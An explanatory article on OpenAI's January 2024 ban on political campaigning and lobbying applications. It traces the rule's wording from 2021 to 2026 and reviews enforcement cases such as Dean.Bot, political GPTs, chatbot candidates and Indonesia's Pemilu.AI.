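# OpenAI's January 2024 election policy and its ban on campaigning and lobbying applications

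## What did OpenAI announce in January 2024, and whom did the rules bind?

On 15 January 2024 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, published a post titled *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*. The post explained how the company meant to limit misuse of its products during that year's elections. Most headlines were about the rule against building applications for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI also prohibited chatbots that pose as real people, such as candidates, and applications that discourage people from voting.

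More than 50 countries were preparing to hold national elections in 2024, AP News reported in *Here's how ChatGPT maker OpenAI plans to deter election misinformation in 2024* (2024). ChatGPT had been released only in November 2022, and Axios, in *OpenAI unveils plans for tackling abuse ahead of 2024 elections*, called 2024 the first major election cycle in which voters, governments and campaigns would all have easy access to generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request).

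The rules in the post came from OpenAI's Usage Policies, its published terms for using its products. These terms have no force as law, but OpenAI can cut off access for people who break them. Most developers of large AI models publish similar policies, though they differ on political uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) counted 46 prohibited uses in OpenAI's terms and listed OpenAI among nine start-ups that explicitly prohibited political content such as campaigning or lobbying. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such prohibition.

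In January 2024, people used OpenAI's models in three ways. Most people typed requests into ChatGPT. Software developers could instead use the API, an interface for putting OpenAI's models into their own websites and programs. Since November 2023, customers had also been able to make GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that a user can set up and share without programming. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains that GPTs run inside ChatGPT, and that a developer who wants an assistant in an outside product has to use the API. A builder is a person who makes an application or a GPT for others.

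GPTs were very new when OpenAI published its election post. OpenAI had opened the GPT Store, its public catalogue of shared GPTs, on 10 January, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches GPT Store to capitalize on ChatGPT's consumer success* (2024). OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing the GPT Store*, reported that users had already created over 3 million GPTs. Building an assistant on OpenAI's models had until recently required some skill, but now any paying customer could do it.

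### The four election rules

OpenAI listed four items in the post under the words "A few to highlight for elections".

OpenAI said it was banning campaigning and lobbying applications "until we know more", because it was "still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion". Personalized persuasion means fitting a message to the traits or views of one person or group to change what they think or do. A language model makes this easy, since it can write a separate version of an appeal for every name on a list. OpenAI did not assert that its tools were persuasive. It presented the ban as a precaution and gave no date, threshold or test for lifting it.

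The reason also covers fewer applications than the rule. An application that writes the same leaflet for every household in a district personalises nothing, but it is still a political campaigning application. The reason fits lobbying even less well, because lobbyists address a small number of legislators and officials and have always tailored what they say to each of them. OpenAI did not explain why it grouped campaigning and lobbying together.

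OpenAI barred builders from creating chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates, or institutions, such as local governments. It based this rule on trust, saying that people want to know "that they are interacting with a real person, business, or government". A chatbot posing as a local government could misdirect voters without mentioning any candidate.

OpenAI also prohibited applications that deter people from taking part in democratic processes, a practice it later called demobilization. Its examples were misrepresenting the voting process, such as when or where to vote or who is eligible, and discouraging voting, for instance by claiming that a vote is meaningless. The claim that a vote is meaningless is an opinion, so the rule covered more than false information. OpenAI gave no separate reason for the rule beyond its general statement earlier in the post that it did not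 want its technology to undermine the democratic process.

Finally, OpenAI announced that users of GPTs could now report possible violations to the company. It mentioned no equivalent for applications that developers ran on their own websites through the API.

The rest of the post concerned images and voting information. OpenAI had begun to attach cryptographic credentials to DALL-E 3 images so that viewers could trace their origin, and it was testing a tool to detect such images. DALL-E already declined requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. In the United States, ChatGPT would send people who asked procedural questions, such as where to vote, to CanIVote.org, a website that OpenAI promoted with the National Association of Secretaries of State. In an update of 8 November 2024, the company reported about 1 million such referrals in the month before the election. It also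 estimated that DALL-E had refused at least 250,000 requests for images of the leading politicians.

### Where the campaigning clause stood

The post of 15 January was a summary that, as AP News noted, mixed existing policies with newer initiatives. The campaigning ban was one of the existing policies. OpenAI had rewritten its Usage Policies on 10 January, the day the GPT Store opened, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes that revision as clearer, with "more service-specific guidance". The February 2023 version had already restricted campaigning for all users.

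Press coverage of the rewrite mostly concerned the removal of a ban on "military and warfare" uses, but OpenAI's answers about that change also explain the new structure. In EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording*, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix described the aim as "a set of universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", now that everyday users could build GPTs. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) reported that OpenAI divided its rules into universal policies for everyone, a second list for the API, and a third for people who built GPTs.

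OpenAI has since replaced the page several times, so we have to rely on copies to establish where the campaigning clause appeared. The fullest copy is from another company, Lunar AI (2024), which adapted OpenAI's text and published it under its own name with the same effective date of 10 January 2024. The adaptation is imperfect, as one rule still mentions OpenAI's product in the phrase "the purpose of your GPT". In this copy, the campaigning clause appears in both the API list and the GPT list, but not among the universal policies.

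An adapted copy is weak evidence by itself, but other records support parts of it. Bai describes the same division into three lists. For the API list, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* quotes Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, referring to "our API usage policies which disallow political campaigning". The wording of the clause is also secure, since the Mozilla Foundation quoted it from OpenAI's policy in the same words that Lunar AI used. However, only Lunar AI's copy shows that the clause was in the GPT list and not in the universal policies. OpenAI's election post is consistent with this, since it refers to people who "build applications".

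In Lunar AI's copy the election-related rules fall across the three lists as follows.

| Rule | Every user | API developers | Builders of GPTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing of output to defraud, spam or mislead | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| No political campaigning or lobbying | – | Applies | Applies |
| No deterring people from democratic participation | – | Applies | Applies |
| No impersonation without consent or legal right | – | Applies | Applies |
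| Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious | – | Applies | – |
| No misleading others about a GPT's purpose | – | – | Applies |

If the copy is accurate on this point, the campaigning clause did not cover a campaign worker who asked ChatGPT for a draft speech. The worker still had to follow the universal policies, which prohibited using the output to mislead, defame or spam people but did not single out political work. Several outlets reported otherwise in their headlines. The Washington Post ran *OpenAI won't let politicians use its tech for campaigning, for now* (2024), and CDO Magazine, a trade publication, ran *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Use in Political Campaigning* (2024). The Daily Beast's *OpenAI is banning politicians from using ChatGPT in campaigns* went furthest, since it named both politicians and ChatGPT. Axios followed the policy's wording and reported a ban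 on building applications.

The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI's own post referred to the "Usage Policies for ChatGPT and the API" without mentioning that the lists differed, and readers could see the limit only by noticing the word "build". OpenAI used the word again in slides from May 2024, which a California Senate committee has published. The slides listed political campaigning and lobbying among the things that its policy prevented from "being built on top of our technology".

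For the API, however, "build" was too narrow a description. In Lunar AI's copy, the API rules cover "all use of our APIs", and the opening paragraph refers to builders who create applications "for themselves or others". Under that wording, the rules bound a campaign analyst who wrote a short script to draft speeches through the API, even if nobody else ever ran it. The clause did not apply if the same analyst typed the same request into ChatGPT. According to the copy, OpenAI treated the API differently because it "introduces new capabilities with scalable impact". Someone typing requests into a chat window by hand can produce only a limited amount.

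OpenAI also applied its restrictions to people who were not running for office. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) reproduces a warning that OpenAI sent when the research involved generating political speeches. According to the message, the Usage Policies restricted the use of "our scaled services for political campaigning or lobbying", and the recipient's organisation had three calendar days to stop.

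Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that terms of service can bind at most the parties who deal with the AI company, not others who receive the output. If a consultant generated leaflets in breach of the API rules and gave them to a campaign, OpenAI could act against the consultant's account. On this view, the rules would not bind the campaign, because it had not agreed to them.

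### The rules for GPTs and the GPT Store

The GPT list prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, "including" the production of campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". This example matches the concern about personalized persuasion in the election post, but it does not narrow the ban. A GPT that wrote identical campaign leaflets for all voters was also prohibited.

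Two more rules in the list apply to elections. Builders could not impersonate another individual or organisation "without consent or legal right". The post was stricter, ruling out chatbots that pretend to be real people with no exception for consent. The impersonation rule in the Usage Policies would have allowed a chatbot in a candidate's likeness if the candidate authorised it, but the campaigning clause would still have barred it from seeking votes. Builders also could not mislead others about the purpose of their GPT, so calling a campaign tool a neutral voting guide would have broken this rule as well as the campaigning clause.

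These rules covered GPTs whether or not they appeared in the Store. OpenAI set extra conditions for the Store. Bai and BOOM's *OpenAI rules breached AI girlfriends swarm GPT Store hours after launch* report only nonpolitical ones, which excluded GPTs with profanity in their names, GPTs that depicted or promoted graphic violence, and GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship or regulated activities.

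OpenAI relied on automated systems, human review and user reports to find violations. Bai quotes the penalties as "warnings, sharing restrictions, or ineligibility for inclusion in the GPT Store or monetisation". Monetisation referred to OpenAI's plan to pay American builders according to how much people used their GPTs. OpenAI could also suspend or close the whole account. Its *Service terms* make builders responsible for ensuring that their GPTs comply with the Usage Policies.

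### What the text left undefined

The January 2024 text does not define "political campaigning". A program that writes appeals to vote for a named candidate clearly counts, but other cases are harder to classify. A campaign might want a tool to schedule its volunteers or summarise its polling, which would help the campaign without persuading anyone. A charity might run advertisements on an issue that divides the parties. Builders in 2024 had no definition to apply to these cases. OpenAI later published one, and by 2026 its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* tied the term to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

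"Lobbying" was also ambiguous. In ordinary use, it can mean the registered, paid profession or any attempt to influence a legislator. Under the broader meaning, a GPT that helped residents write to their council about a bus route would count as a lobbying tool.

OpenAI did not specify how much use counted as building. This mattered mainly for GPTs, since the API rules covered all use. The list in Lunar AI's copy concerns "experiences for others", which fits a GPT in the public Store and probably one that a campaign office shares among its staff. A private GPT that a speechwriter set up is harder to place, because it does little more than save the writer from retyping instructions. Volume might have been a better test. In 2023 Kim Malfacini of OpenAI's trust and safety team told The New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow",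 as quoted by a user of OpenAI's developer forum in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*. But the January 2024 clause contained no measure of scale. As written, it prohibited a developer from drafting even one campaign letter through the API but allowed a volunteer to draft five hundred in ChatGPT, provided that the letters were honest and the volunteer did not send them as spam.

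## How does the policy compare with OpenAI's earlier and later rules?

OpenAI had restricted political uses of its models for more than two years when it published the January 2024 election post, and it still restricts them. At different times it has banned all content meant to influence politics, all campaigning and lobbying, a short list of campaign uses, and building campaign applications. In 2026 it defined campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale.

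### Rules before 2023

In 2021 OpenAI controlled the use of its API mainly by deciding which applications could launch. Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, part of a 2021 book on the language model GPT-3, explains that OpenAI had to review and approve every application before it went live. The oldest entry in OpenAI's changelog, dated 26 February 2021, reads "Clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". The entry gives no reason and does not mention politics. But a program that writes social media posts automatically could be used to flood a platform with political messages, so this early rule partly overlapped with the 2024 ban on campaigning applications.

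OpenAI's rules named political content in November 2021, when the company removed the waiting list for its API and published categories of content that users could not knowingly generate or let others generate (OpenAI, 2021). The political category covered campaign content and content "attempting to influence the political process." It was broader than any later version. Read literally, it ruled out an opinion article about a tax bill or a resident's letter to a councillor, even if no candidate or lobbyist was involved.

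An early copy of OpenAI's separate *Sharing & Publication Policy* let writers publish work produced with the API only if its topics were unrelated to "political campaigns, adult content, spam, hateful content" and other harmful uses. That wording left it unclear whether they could publish even a neutral history of an election campaign.

In late 2022 OpenAI stopped checking applications before launch. According to the changelog, it dropped the requirement for approval on 25 October and the requirement to register applications on 9 November. OpenAI would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. The written rules mattered more after this change, because a developer could launch a campaign tool before anyone at OpenAI had looked at it.

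### From a blanket ban to four uses in 2023

On 15 February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on applications and its rules on content into a single set of Usage Policies for "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services". The policies listed "Political campaigning or lobbying" as a disallowed use, with no definition or examples. As written, the ban covered a volunteer who asked ChatGPT for a slogan as well as a company that sold campaign software.

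The February text also had two rules for chatbots. Automated systems had to tell users that they were AI. A product that simulated another person needed either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", unless the person was a historical public figure.

The blanket ban lasted about six weeks at most. In late March, Goldmacher (2023) reported in *A Campaign Aide Didn't Write That Email. A.I. Did*, a New York Times article, that the Democratic National Committee was testing AI for first drafts of fundraising messages. Three people briefed on the work said that the committee had experimented with ChatGPT. The February wording disallowed this, but Kim Malfacini, who had helped to write the rules, told the newspaper that they targeted only use at scale. After the newspaper's enquiry, OpenAI revised the rules to specify that they prohibited "generating high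 volumes of campaign materials".

Other press accounts describe the rest of the March rules. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a ban on aiming campaign materials at specific demographics and a ban on campaign chatbots that give out information or engage in political advocacy or lobbying. Semafor mentions a ban on building products for political campaigning or lobbying. Including the ban on producing high volumes of campaign materials, the rules named four prohibited uses.

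Malfacini's explanation accounts for only some of the March prohibitions. The March rules also prohibited a single letter aimed at one group of voters and a chatbot with a dozen visitors, though neither is scaled use. A campaign could still use ChatGPT to draft a speech or an occasional press release.

OpenAI's changelog has no entry for this revision, or for any other between 15 February 2023 and 10 January 2024. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's refusals, adds to the evidence of the change from press reports. It reproduces part of the Usage Policies from a copy archived on 10 January 2024, in which the item on economic harm lists examples, such as gambling and payday lending, that the February 2023 text lacks. OpenAI had therefore edited the page in between. Anyone relying on the changelog would conclude that the blanket ban lasted until January 2024 and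 overestimate how much the January rewrite relaxed the rules for people who only chatted with ChatGPT.

The March wording didn't define "high volumes" with a number, which created a practical problem for developers. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a developer pointed out that most political fundraising emails come from firms that work for dozens of campaigns, so a firm's total could be very large even if each campaign needed only a few messages. The developer asked whether such a firm could use OpenAI's models, and noted that the publication policy still excluded content related to political campaigns. A later version of OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* omits "political campaigns" from its list of excluded content but keeps adult content, spam and hateful content.

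### FiscalNote and "grassroots advocacy"

In May 2023 OpenAI told FiscalNote, which sells data to lobbyists and policy advocates in Washington, that it could not advertise the use of ChatGPT for politics, Semafor reported. FiscalNote had announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in "the multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". It deleted the passage and added an editor's note limiting the use to "grassroots advocacy campaigns". A spokesperson said FiscalNote had never intended to break the rules and had removed the text to "ensure clarity".

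The press release concerned two connected products, VoterVoice and SmartCheck. VoterVoice helps well-funded interest groups send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials for or against legislation. OpenAI did not object to SmartCheck, which used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their email campaigns, for example on subject lines and the number of links.

That result is hard to derive from the rules. SmartCheck helped groups put pressure on legislators, which is lobbying in the broad sense. OpenAI may have distinguished between professional lobbyists and groups of ordinary citizens, or between advising on an email and writing it, but the reported March wording contains neither distinction. Engadget later described grassroots advocacy as an exception in OpenAI's policy, but the phrase appears in FiscalNote's editor's note, and neither the February 2023 text nor the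 January 2024 clause has such an exception. The category is also hard to apply, since an industry group can pay for a campaign in which individual constituents send the messages.

OpenAI told Semafor that it was developing a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag when users asked ChatGPT for large volumes of text about elections or lobbying. So volume was still OpenAI's main concern two months after Malfacini's interview, but OpenAI left it out of the January 2024 clause.

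### One list for everyone in October 2025

OpenAI came to rely more on its campaigning rule in April 2025, when it stopped testing its models for persuasion risk before release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead address that risk through monitoring and its terms of service, including the restrictions on campaigning and lobbying.

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI abolished the separate lists for the API and for GPTs. Its new Usage Policies apply to everyone and prohibit "any use for" activities including "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". The saved copy of OpenAI's page does not define campaigning or mention volume or targeting. For a campaign worker using ChatGPT, the written rule was again as strict as in February 2023.

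OpenAI listed campaigning and lobbying under a general ban on using its services to manipulate or deceive people, or to interfere with their rights. A campaign could make only a weak argument that honest persuasion falls outside the ban. The same list includes automated decisions about housing and credit, which need not deceive anyone, and the phrase "any use" leaves little room for an exception.

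The October 2025 text also no longer requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It prohibits impersonation, and it prohibits using a person's likeness without consent where this could confuse people about what is authentic.

### The 2026 definition

In 2026 an OpenAI help page defined political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that advocates for or against a candidate, a political party or a ballot measure (a question put directly to voters). The advocacy can be direct or implied, and the messaging can be text, audio or images. The restrictions apply to all users, including people who do not work for a campaign.

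OpenAI explicitly allows campaigns to prepare internal memos, plan events, summarise polling, analyse data, write code, handle compliance work and brainstorm slogans. They can also draft speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. These permissions settle some cases that the January 2024 clause left open, such as a tool for organising a campaign's events or summarising its polls.

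OpenAI prohibits the creation or automated distribution of campaign emails, texts, direct messages, robocalls and social media posts. It also prohibits public-facing campaign chatbots, fake endorsements and connecting message-writing to outside distribution tools. Messages written for particular individuals or segments of the electorate are banned "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". Campaigns also may not use OpenAI's tools to work out which voter or donor should receive which message, even if the tools write nothing. A campaign can therefore ask ChatGPT which issues came up most often in its survey, but not which people on its list should get the leaflet about rent.

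The page gives no number for "scaled". Judging by the examples, OpenAI cares more about how a message reaches people than how many it reaches. A staffer can draft a speech that millions will watch on television, because a person delivers it. By the same logic, a script that hundreds of volunteers read over the phone appears acceptable, while a robocall with the same words is not.

A single email is harder to classify. The list of prohibited examples includes campaign emails with no minimum quantity, although the definition requires scale. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) permits "everyday writing" by campaigns. A volunteer who wants ChatGPT to polish one email to local party members could find support for the view that this is allowed or that it is prohibited.

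OpenAI still does not define lobbying. A message sent through FiscalNote's VoterVoice could ask a senator to oppose a bill without supporting any candidate, party or ballot measure. That message would fall outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning, but OpenAI could still treat it as lobbying. The help page does not distinguish between professional lobbyists and residents who send such messages, and it makes no exception for grassroots groups.

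The 2026 election post applies the same definition and adds that advertisers cannot run political ads on OpenAI's platform "this cycle". Unlike the restriction on campaign messaging, this rule covers which ads can run in ChatGPT, whoever wrote them. In an update on 20 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, OpenAI confirmed both prohibitions and specified that the ban on scaled messaging includes images and video.

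OpenAI also changed some of the other measures from its 2024 post. In 2024 ChatGPT sent voters to CanIVote.org, but by October 2026 it displayed details of registration, deadlines and polling places directly, using information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials. For images, OpenAI added SynthID, an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot, alongside its cryptographic credentials.

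The current Usage Policies took effect on 20 November 2026. Their item on campaigning has the same wording as in October 2025, except that OpenAI now links "political campaigning" to the help page. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the other changes, which concern the training of rival models, young people, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access. As in March 2023, OpenAI narrowed the rule, this time through the new definition, without recording the change in the changelog.

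The November text also allows OpenAI to exempt approved partners from "certain restrictions" case by case. The only example it describes in detail is national security and law enforcement work. OpenAI does not say whether a campaign could apply for an exemption.

### Four requests under five versions of the rule

The table shows how each version treats four requests. In the first two, a campaign staffer types directly into ChatGPT. In the last, a candidate's campaign runs a chatbot that speaks as the candidate, discloses that it is AI, and answers voters' questions about the candidate's positions. The March 2023 column is based on the press accounts, and the 2026 column combines the Usage Policies with the help page.

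| Request | February 2023 | March 2023 | January 2024 | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft one campaign speech | Prohibited | Allowed | Probably allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Write a fundraising text aimed at mothers | Prohibited | Prohibited | Unclear, probably allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Use an API tool to write 10,000 personalized campaign emails | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
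| Run a candidate chatbot that discloses it is AI | Unclear, probably prohibited | Prohibited | Unclear, probably prohibited | Unclear, probably prohibited | Prohibited |

Only the email tool is clearly banned under every version of the rules. In March 2023 it would have broken the rules on volume and campaign products, and also the rule on demographic targeting if it sorted voters by group.

The rule on the speech changed three times. The two prohibitions follow from the unqualified words "political campaigning", and OpenAI may never have meant to enforce them against a single speech, given what Malfacini told The New York Times weeks after the February text appeared. The January 2024 answer depends on Lunar AI's copy of the policy. Bai's summary is slight evidence against it, since it describes the universal list as incorporating the existing restrictions. The same request through the API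 was prohibited. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* reproduces an OpenAI warning about "scaled services", which probably meant the API.

The fundraising text is the strangest case. Targeting a demographic group was the only example OpenAI kept in its January 2024 clause, yet the staffer could probably do it in ChatGPT. The Mozilla Foundation read the clause differently and treated personalized ads made with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription as a breach.

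Readers could also disagree about whether the clause covers material with no target group. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how researchers compare attacks on AI models, examines a request for persuasive scripts for calling constituents. It classes the request as borderline because the clause might cover only scripts aimed at a specific population. The broader reading is better, since "including" introduces targeting as an example of campaigning rather than a condition.

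With disclosure and consent, the chatbot would have satisfied the February 2023 rules on automated systems and simulated people. Most people would probably consider answering voters' questions to be campaigning when the candidate's own campaign runs the chatbot, but the February 2023, January 2024 and October 2025 texts leave this unclear. The January 2024 election post also barred chatbots that "pretend" to be candidates, but a chatbot that announces it is AI arguably does not pretend. OpenAI avoided these ambiguities in March 2023 and again in 2026 by mentioning campaign chatbots explicitly.

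## Was the policy enforced, and how did the press and researchers react?

OpenAI enforced the campaigning ban in 2024. It suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated a presidential candidate, removed some political GPTs from the GPT Store, and acted against chatbots for candidates in Wyoming and Britain. In the best-documented cases, it acted only after journalists had asked about the product. ChatGPT still wrote campaign messages for reporters and researchers who requested them.

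### First reactions

Early coverage was mostly favourable, with doubts about enforcement. In an AP report published by Newsday (2024), Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, called the plans a positive step but said their value would depend on how OpenAI carried them out. She asked how comprehensive the filters would be for questions about the election process, and whether some items would "slip through the cracks". Her example concerned voting information, but the campaigning ban was harder to police because campaign material is often accurate and looks much like other persuasive writing.

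In the same report, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said it would help if other AI companies adopted similar guidelines, so that enforcement could cover the whole industry. Otherwise, a campaign that lost access to OpenAI's models could switch to a competitor's. The day after the post appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a Bloomberg event in Davos that the company would need "super tight monitoring" that year.

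Axios cautioned that OpenAI could change its policies as the technology developed, citing the recent removal of its military ban. OpenAI had also already loosened its political rules in March 2023.

Casey Newton was more enthusiastic in Platformer's *OpenAI makes an election plan* (2024). He credited OpenAI with banning some new uses before they caused a disaster, and guessed that it was giving up millions in revenue from political customers. But he wrote that a policy is "only half the battle", and described fake videos of the British prime minister that had received as many as 400,000 views on Facebook before Meta removed them.

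In a 19 January radio interview published by Connecticut Public (2024), a journalist said OpenAI was the first company to take this stand and predicted that the ban would be hard to enforce in local races. The prediction was reasonable, since few reporters follow council elections closely. The claim that OpenAI was first is doubtful, because several other start-ups had similar prohibitions and OpenAI itself had restricted political content since 2021.

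It was also somewhat unclear who at OpenAI would enforce the policy. Five days before the election post, Woo and Palazzolo (2024) reported in *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* that the company appeared to have abandoned a months-long search for a new head of trust and safety. OpenAI's post instead described a group drawn from several teams, including legal, engineering and threat intelligence.

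### Dean.Bot

OpenAI made its first known move against a campaign application four days after the post. Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman, was challenging President Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. We Deserve Better, a super PAC that supported Phillips, hired a start-up called Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which talked with website visitors in an imitation of his voice. A super PAC can raise unlimited money to support a candidate but may not coordinate its spending with the candidate's campaign. Matt Krisiloff, one of the super PAC's two founders, had been Altman's chief of staff, according to NY1.

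A disclaimer on the website introduced "an AI voice bot of Congressman Dean Phillips", called it "a fun educational tool" and warned that it might get things wrong.

The Washington Post then asked about OpenAI's prohibitions. Krisiloff told the newspaper on Thursday 18 January that after its enquiry he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology in the bot. The Post published an article noting that OpenAI's rules banned such uses, and OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on Friday. Delphi responded by taking down the new version as well. New Hampshire held its primary the following Tuesday.

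OpenAI could withdraw its own models, but as the attempted switch showed, it could not stop Delphi from running the same bot on someone else's. Delphi gave up the replacement anyway, perhaps because it wanted its OpenAI account back for its other products.

OpenAI said it had removed an account that was "knowingly violating our API usage policies". But Delphi's co-founder, Dara Ladjevardian, told the Post that Delphi had "incorrectly" believed the terms allowed a committee supporting Phillips to create a clone of him, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate*. Delphi apologised and banned political organisations from its own platform.

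OpenAI's statement included no evidence of what Delphi knew. The ban on "political campaigning" is hard to misread when the customer is a committee set up to elect someone, which favours OpenAI's account. But Delphi ran the bot openly, under the candidate's name and with a notice that it was AI. A company that knew it was breaking the rules would have had good reason to be more discreet.

OpenAI cited its bans on political campaigning and on impersonating a person without consent. The disclaimer satisfied neither rule. The campaigning ban had no exception for chatbots that disclose what they are, and the impersonation ban required consent or legal right even if no one was fooled. The disclaimer met only a separate requirement that API chatbots disclose that they are AI.

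Consent would also have been difficult to obtain, given the legal separation between a super PAC and the candidate it supports.

Some reports misidentify Dean.Bot, which was an API application on its own website. *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* (2024) describes it as a custom GPT that OpenAI had banned from the GPT Store, and the Indian outlet BOOM later repeated this. The error suggests that OpenAI was removing political chatbots from its Store in January 2024, when several were still there.

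### Political GPTs in the Store

Two days after OpenAI suspended Delphi, a reporter chatted with "Talk with Donald - 2024", a GPT Store chatbot that imitated Donald Trump. It called Biden a "total disaster" and suggested that the previous election had been rigged, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam* (2024). Its suggested opening lines included "Nuke Russia" and "Don't pay Taxes".

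The Decoder kept checking for two months. "Talk with Donald - 2024" had disappeared by 29 January, but the reporter could not tell whether OpenAI or the builder had removed it. By 7 February some political GPTs were gone, but a GPT called "Trump" had more than 200 chats and a new "Trump Tweets Generator" had more than 60. OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about whether these broke its rules or counted as satire. In March it replied that it had introduced "a new review system" with human and automated checks. Political chatbots were still in the Store then.

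The audiences were tiny, and a joke GPT with 200 chats was unlikely to affect an election. The contrast with Dean.Bot is still awkward for OpenAI, because Dean.Bot ran on an outside website, while the Trump GPTs were in OpenAI's own catalogue, some with the candidate's name in the title. OpenAI could have found them with a simple search. Part of the explanation is the size of the public catalogue, which had grown to more than 330,000 GPTs by March.

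BOOM found at least eight GPTs about Indian elections around the time of the 2024 general election. One of them, "Election Pundit", produced four ideas for advertisements in which the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) would mock the opposition alliance, including a parody of a cooking show with too many chefs. A second GPT, "ElectionGPT", suggested hashtags for attacking the BJP's record on the pandemic. A third, "Fraud Kejri", posed as Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, and ridiculed him in the first person.

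OpenAI took down "Fraud Kejri" soon after BOOM reported it. The company told BOOM that it had reviewed the GPTs and removed those that broke its rules on impersonation and campaigning. A week after its first test, BOOM tried a similar prompt on ElectionGPT, which answered only with a note about staying neutral.

"Fraud Kejri" was a plain case of impersonation. The other examples are less clear, because BOOM's reporter asked for the advertisements. A GPT that explains elections may write party slogans on request because the underlying model does so, even if its builder never intended it for campaigns. The January 2024 rules did not make clear whether a builder had to block such requests.

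### Two chatbot candidates

In June 2024 OpenAI acted against chatbots used by two political candidates. Victor Miller had filed to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to leave all political decisions to VIC, a GPT he had made. In Britain, Steve Endacott was standing for Parliament with "AI Steve", a chatbot that answered voters' questions and helped them propose policies.

These cases tested only the campaigning clause, because VIC did not pretend to be a real person and Endacott had obviously consented to a chatbot in his own name. Kelly reports in *Mayor AI?* that OpenAI told CNN both had broken its policies against political campaigning. This suggests that OpenAI counted answering voters' questions on a candidate's behalf as campaigning, which the January 2024 text had left unclear.

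The penalties did not stop either candidate. Endacott's website kept running on a different model. OpenAI removed the public version of VIC, but Miller said it still worked in his own ChatGPT account. He said he would take it to a library so that voters could question it aloud. He later relaunched VIC on OpenAI's GPT-4 "without punishment", according to GZERO Media. VIC received 327 of 11,036 votes in the August primary and came fourth of six.

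Miller's workaround relied on the difference between building an application and using ChatGPT. A private GPT on one person's account looks like ordinary use. Once voters could talk to it at a library, it was a campaign chatbot again, but OpenAI would have had trouble detecting that from the account alone.

### Indonesia

The largest reported use of OpenAI's models in a 2024 campaign was in Indonesia, which voted on 14 February. Nine senior campaign staffers told Reuters that OpenAI's technology powered many of the AI tools in the election, according to iTnews Asia's *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia goes to the polls*. Yose Rizal, a political consultant, said his app, Pemilu.AI, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write speeches, slogans and social media posts for particular constituencies. He claimed to have sold it to 700 legislative candidates, a number Reuters could not confirm.

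Rizal argued that Pemilu.AI did not create political campaigns and only supported candidates' decisions. That is a weak defence for an app that writes slogans. The app also used demographic data to tailor its output to local voters, which was close to OpenAI's own example of prohibited campaigning.

OpenAI said it was investigating the tools Reuters had identified, but that an initial review had found "no evidence" of its technology being used in the election. That finding is difficult to reconcile with the account of Pemilu.AI's developer, Rizal, who named the OpenAI models he had built on. One possible explanation is that Microsoft hosted Pemilu.AI on its cloud service, Azure. If Rizal also obtained the models through Microsoft, OpenAI may have had little direct information about how he used them.

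The case also supports West's concern about other companies. Rizal was already testing a version of Pemilu.AI on Google's AI, and Google told Reuters that its only restriction on political campaigning with its Bard chatbot was a ban on misinformation.

Coda Story connected Indonesia with Dean.Bot, pointing out that OpenAI had cut off Delphi only after the Post's report. In *AI in Context*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations (2024) asked whether it is better to set a rule that a company cannot enforce fairly across the world or to set no rule and avoid raising expectations. She thought that no AI company could yet fully prevent prohibited uses, and that no digital platform had ever enforced its policies equally in every country. She still considered such commitments valuable, as long as independent reporters and researchers checked them.

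The 2024 cases support part of this criticism. OpenAI acted within days against an American super PAC's bot after a major US newspaper wrote about it. But it also removed GPTs in India after a local outlet complained, so it did not ignore other countries. Press attention explains these actions better than geography does, although American campaigns receive more press attention.

### What happened when people asked ChatGPT

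Two tests looked at ChatGPT itself. They are easy to misread, because the written rules for ordinary users changed between them.

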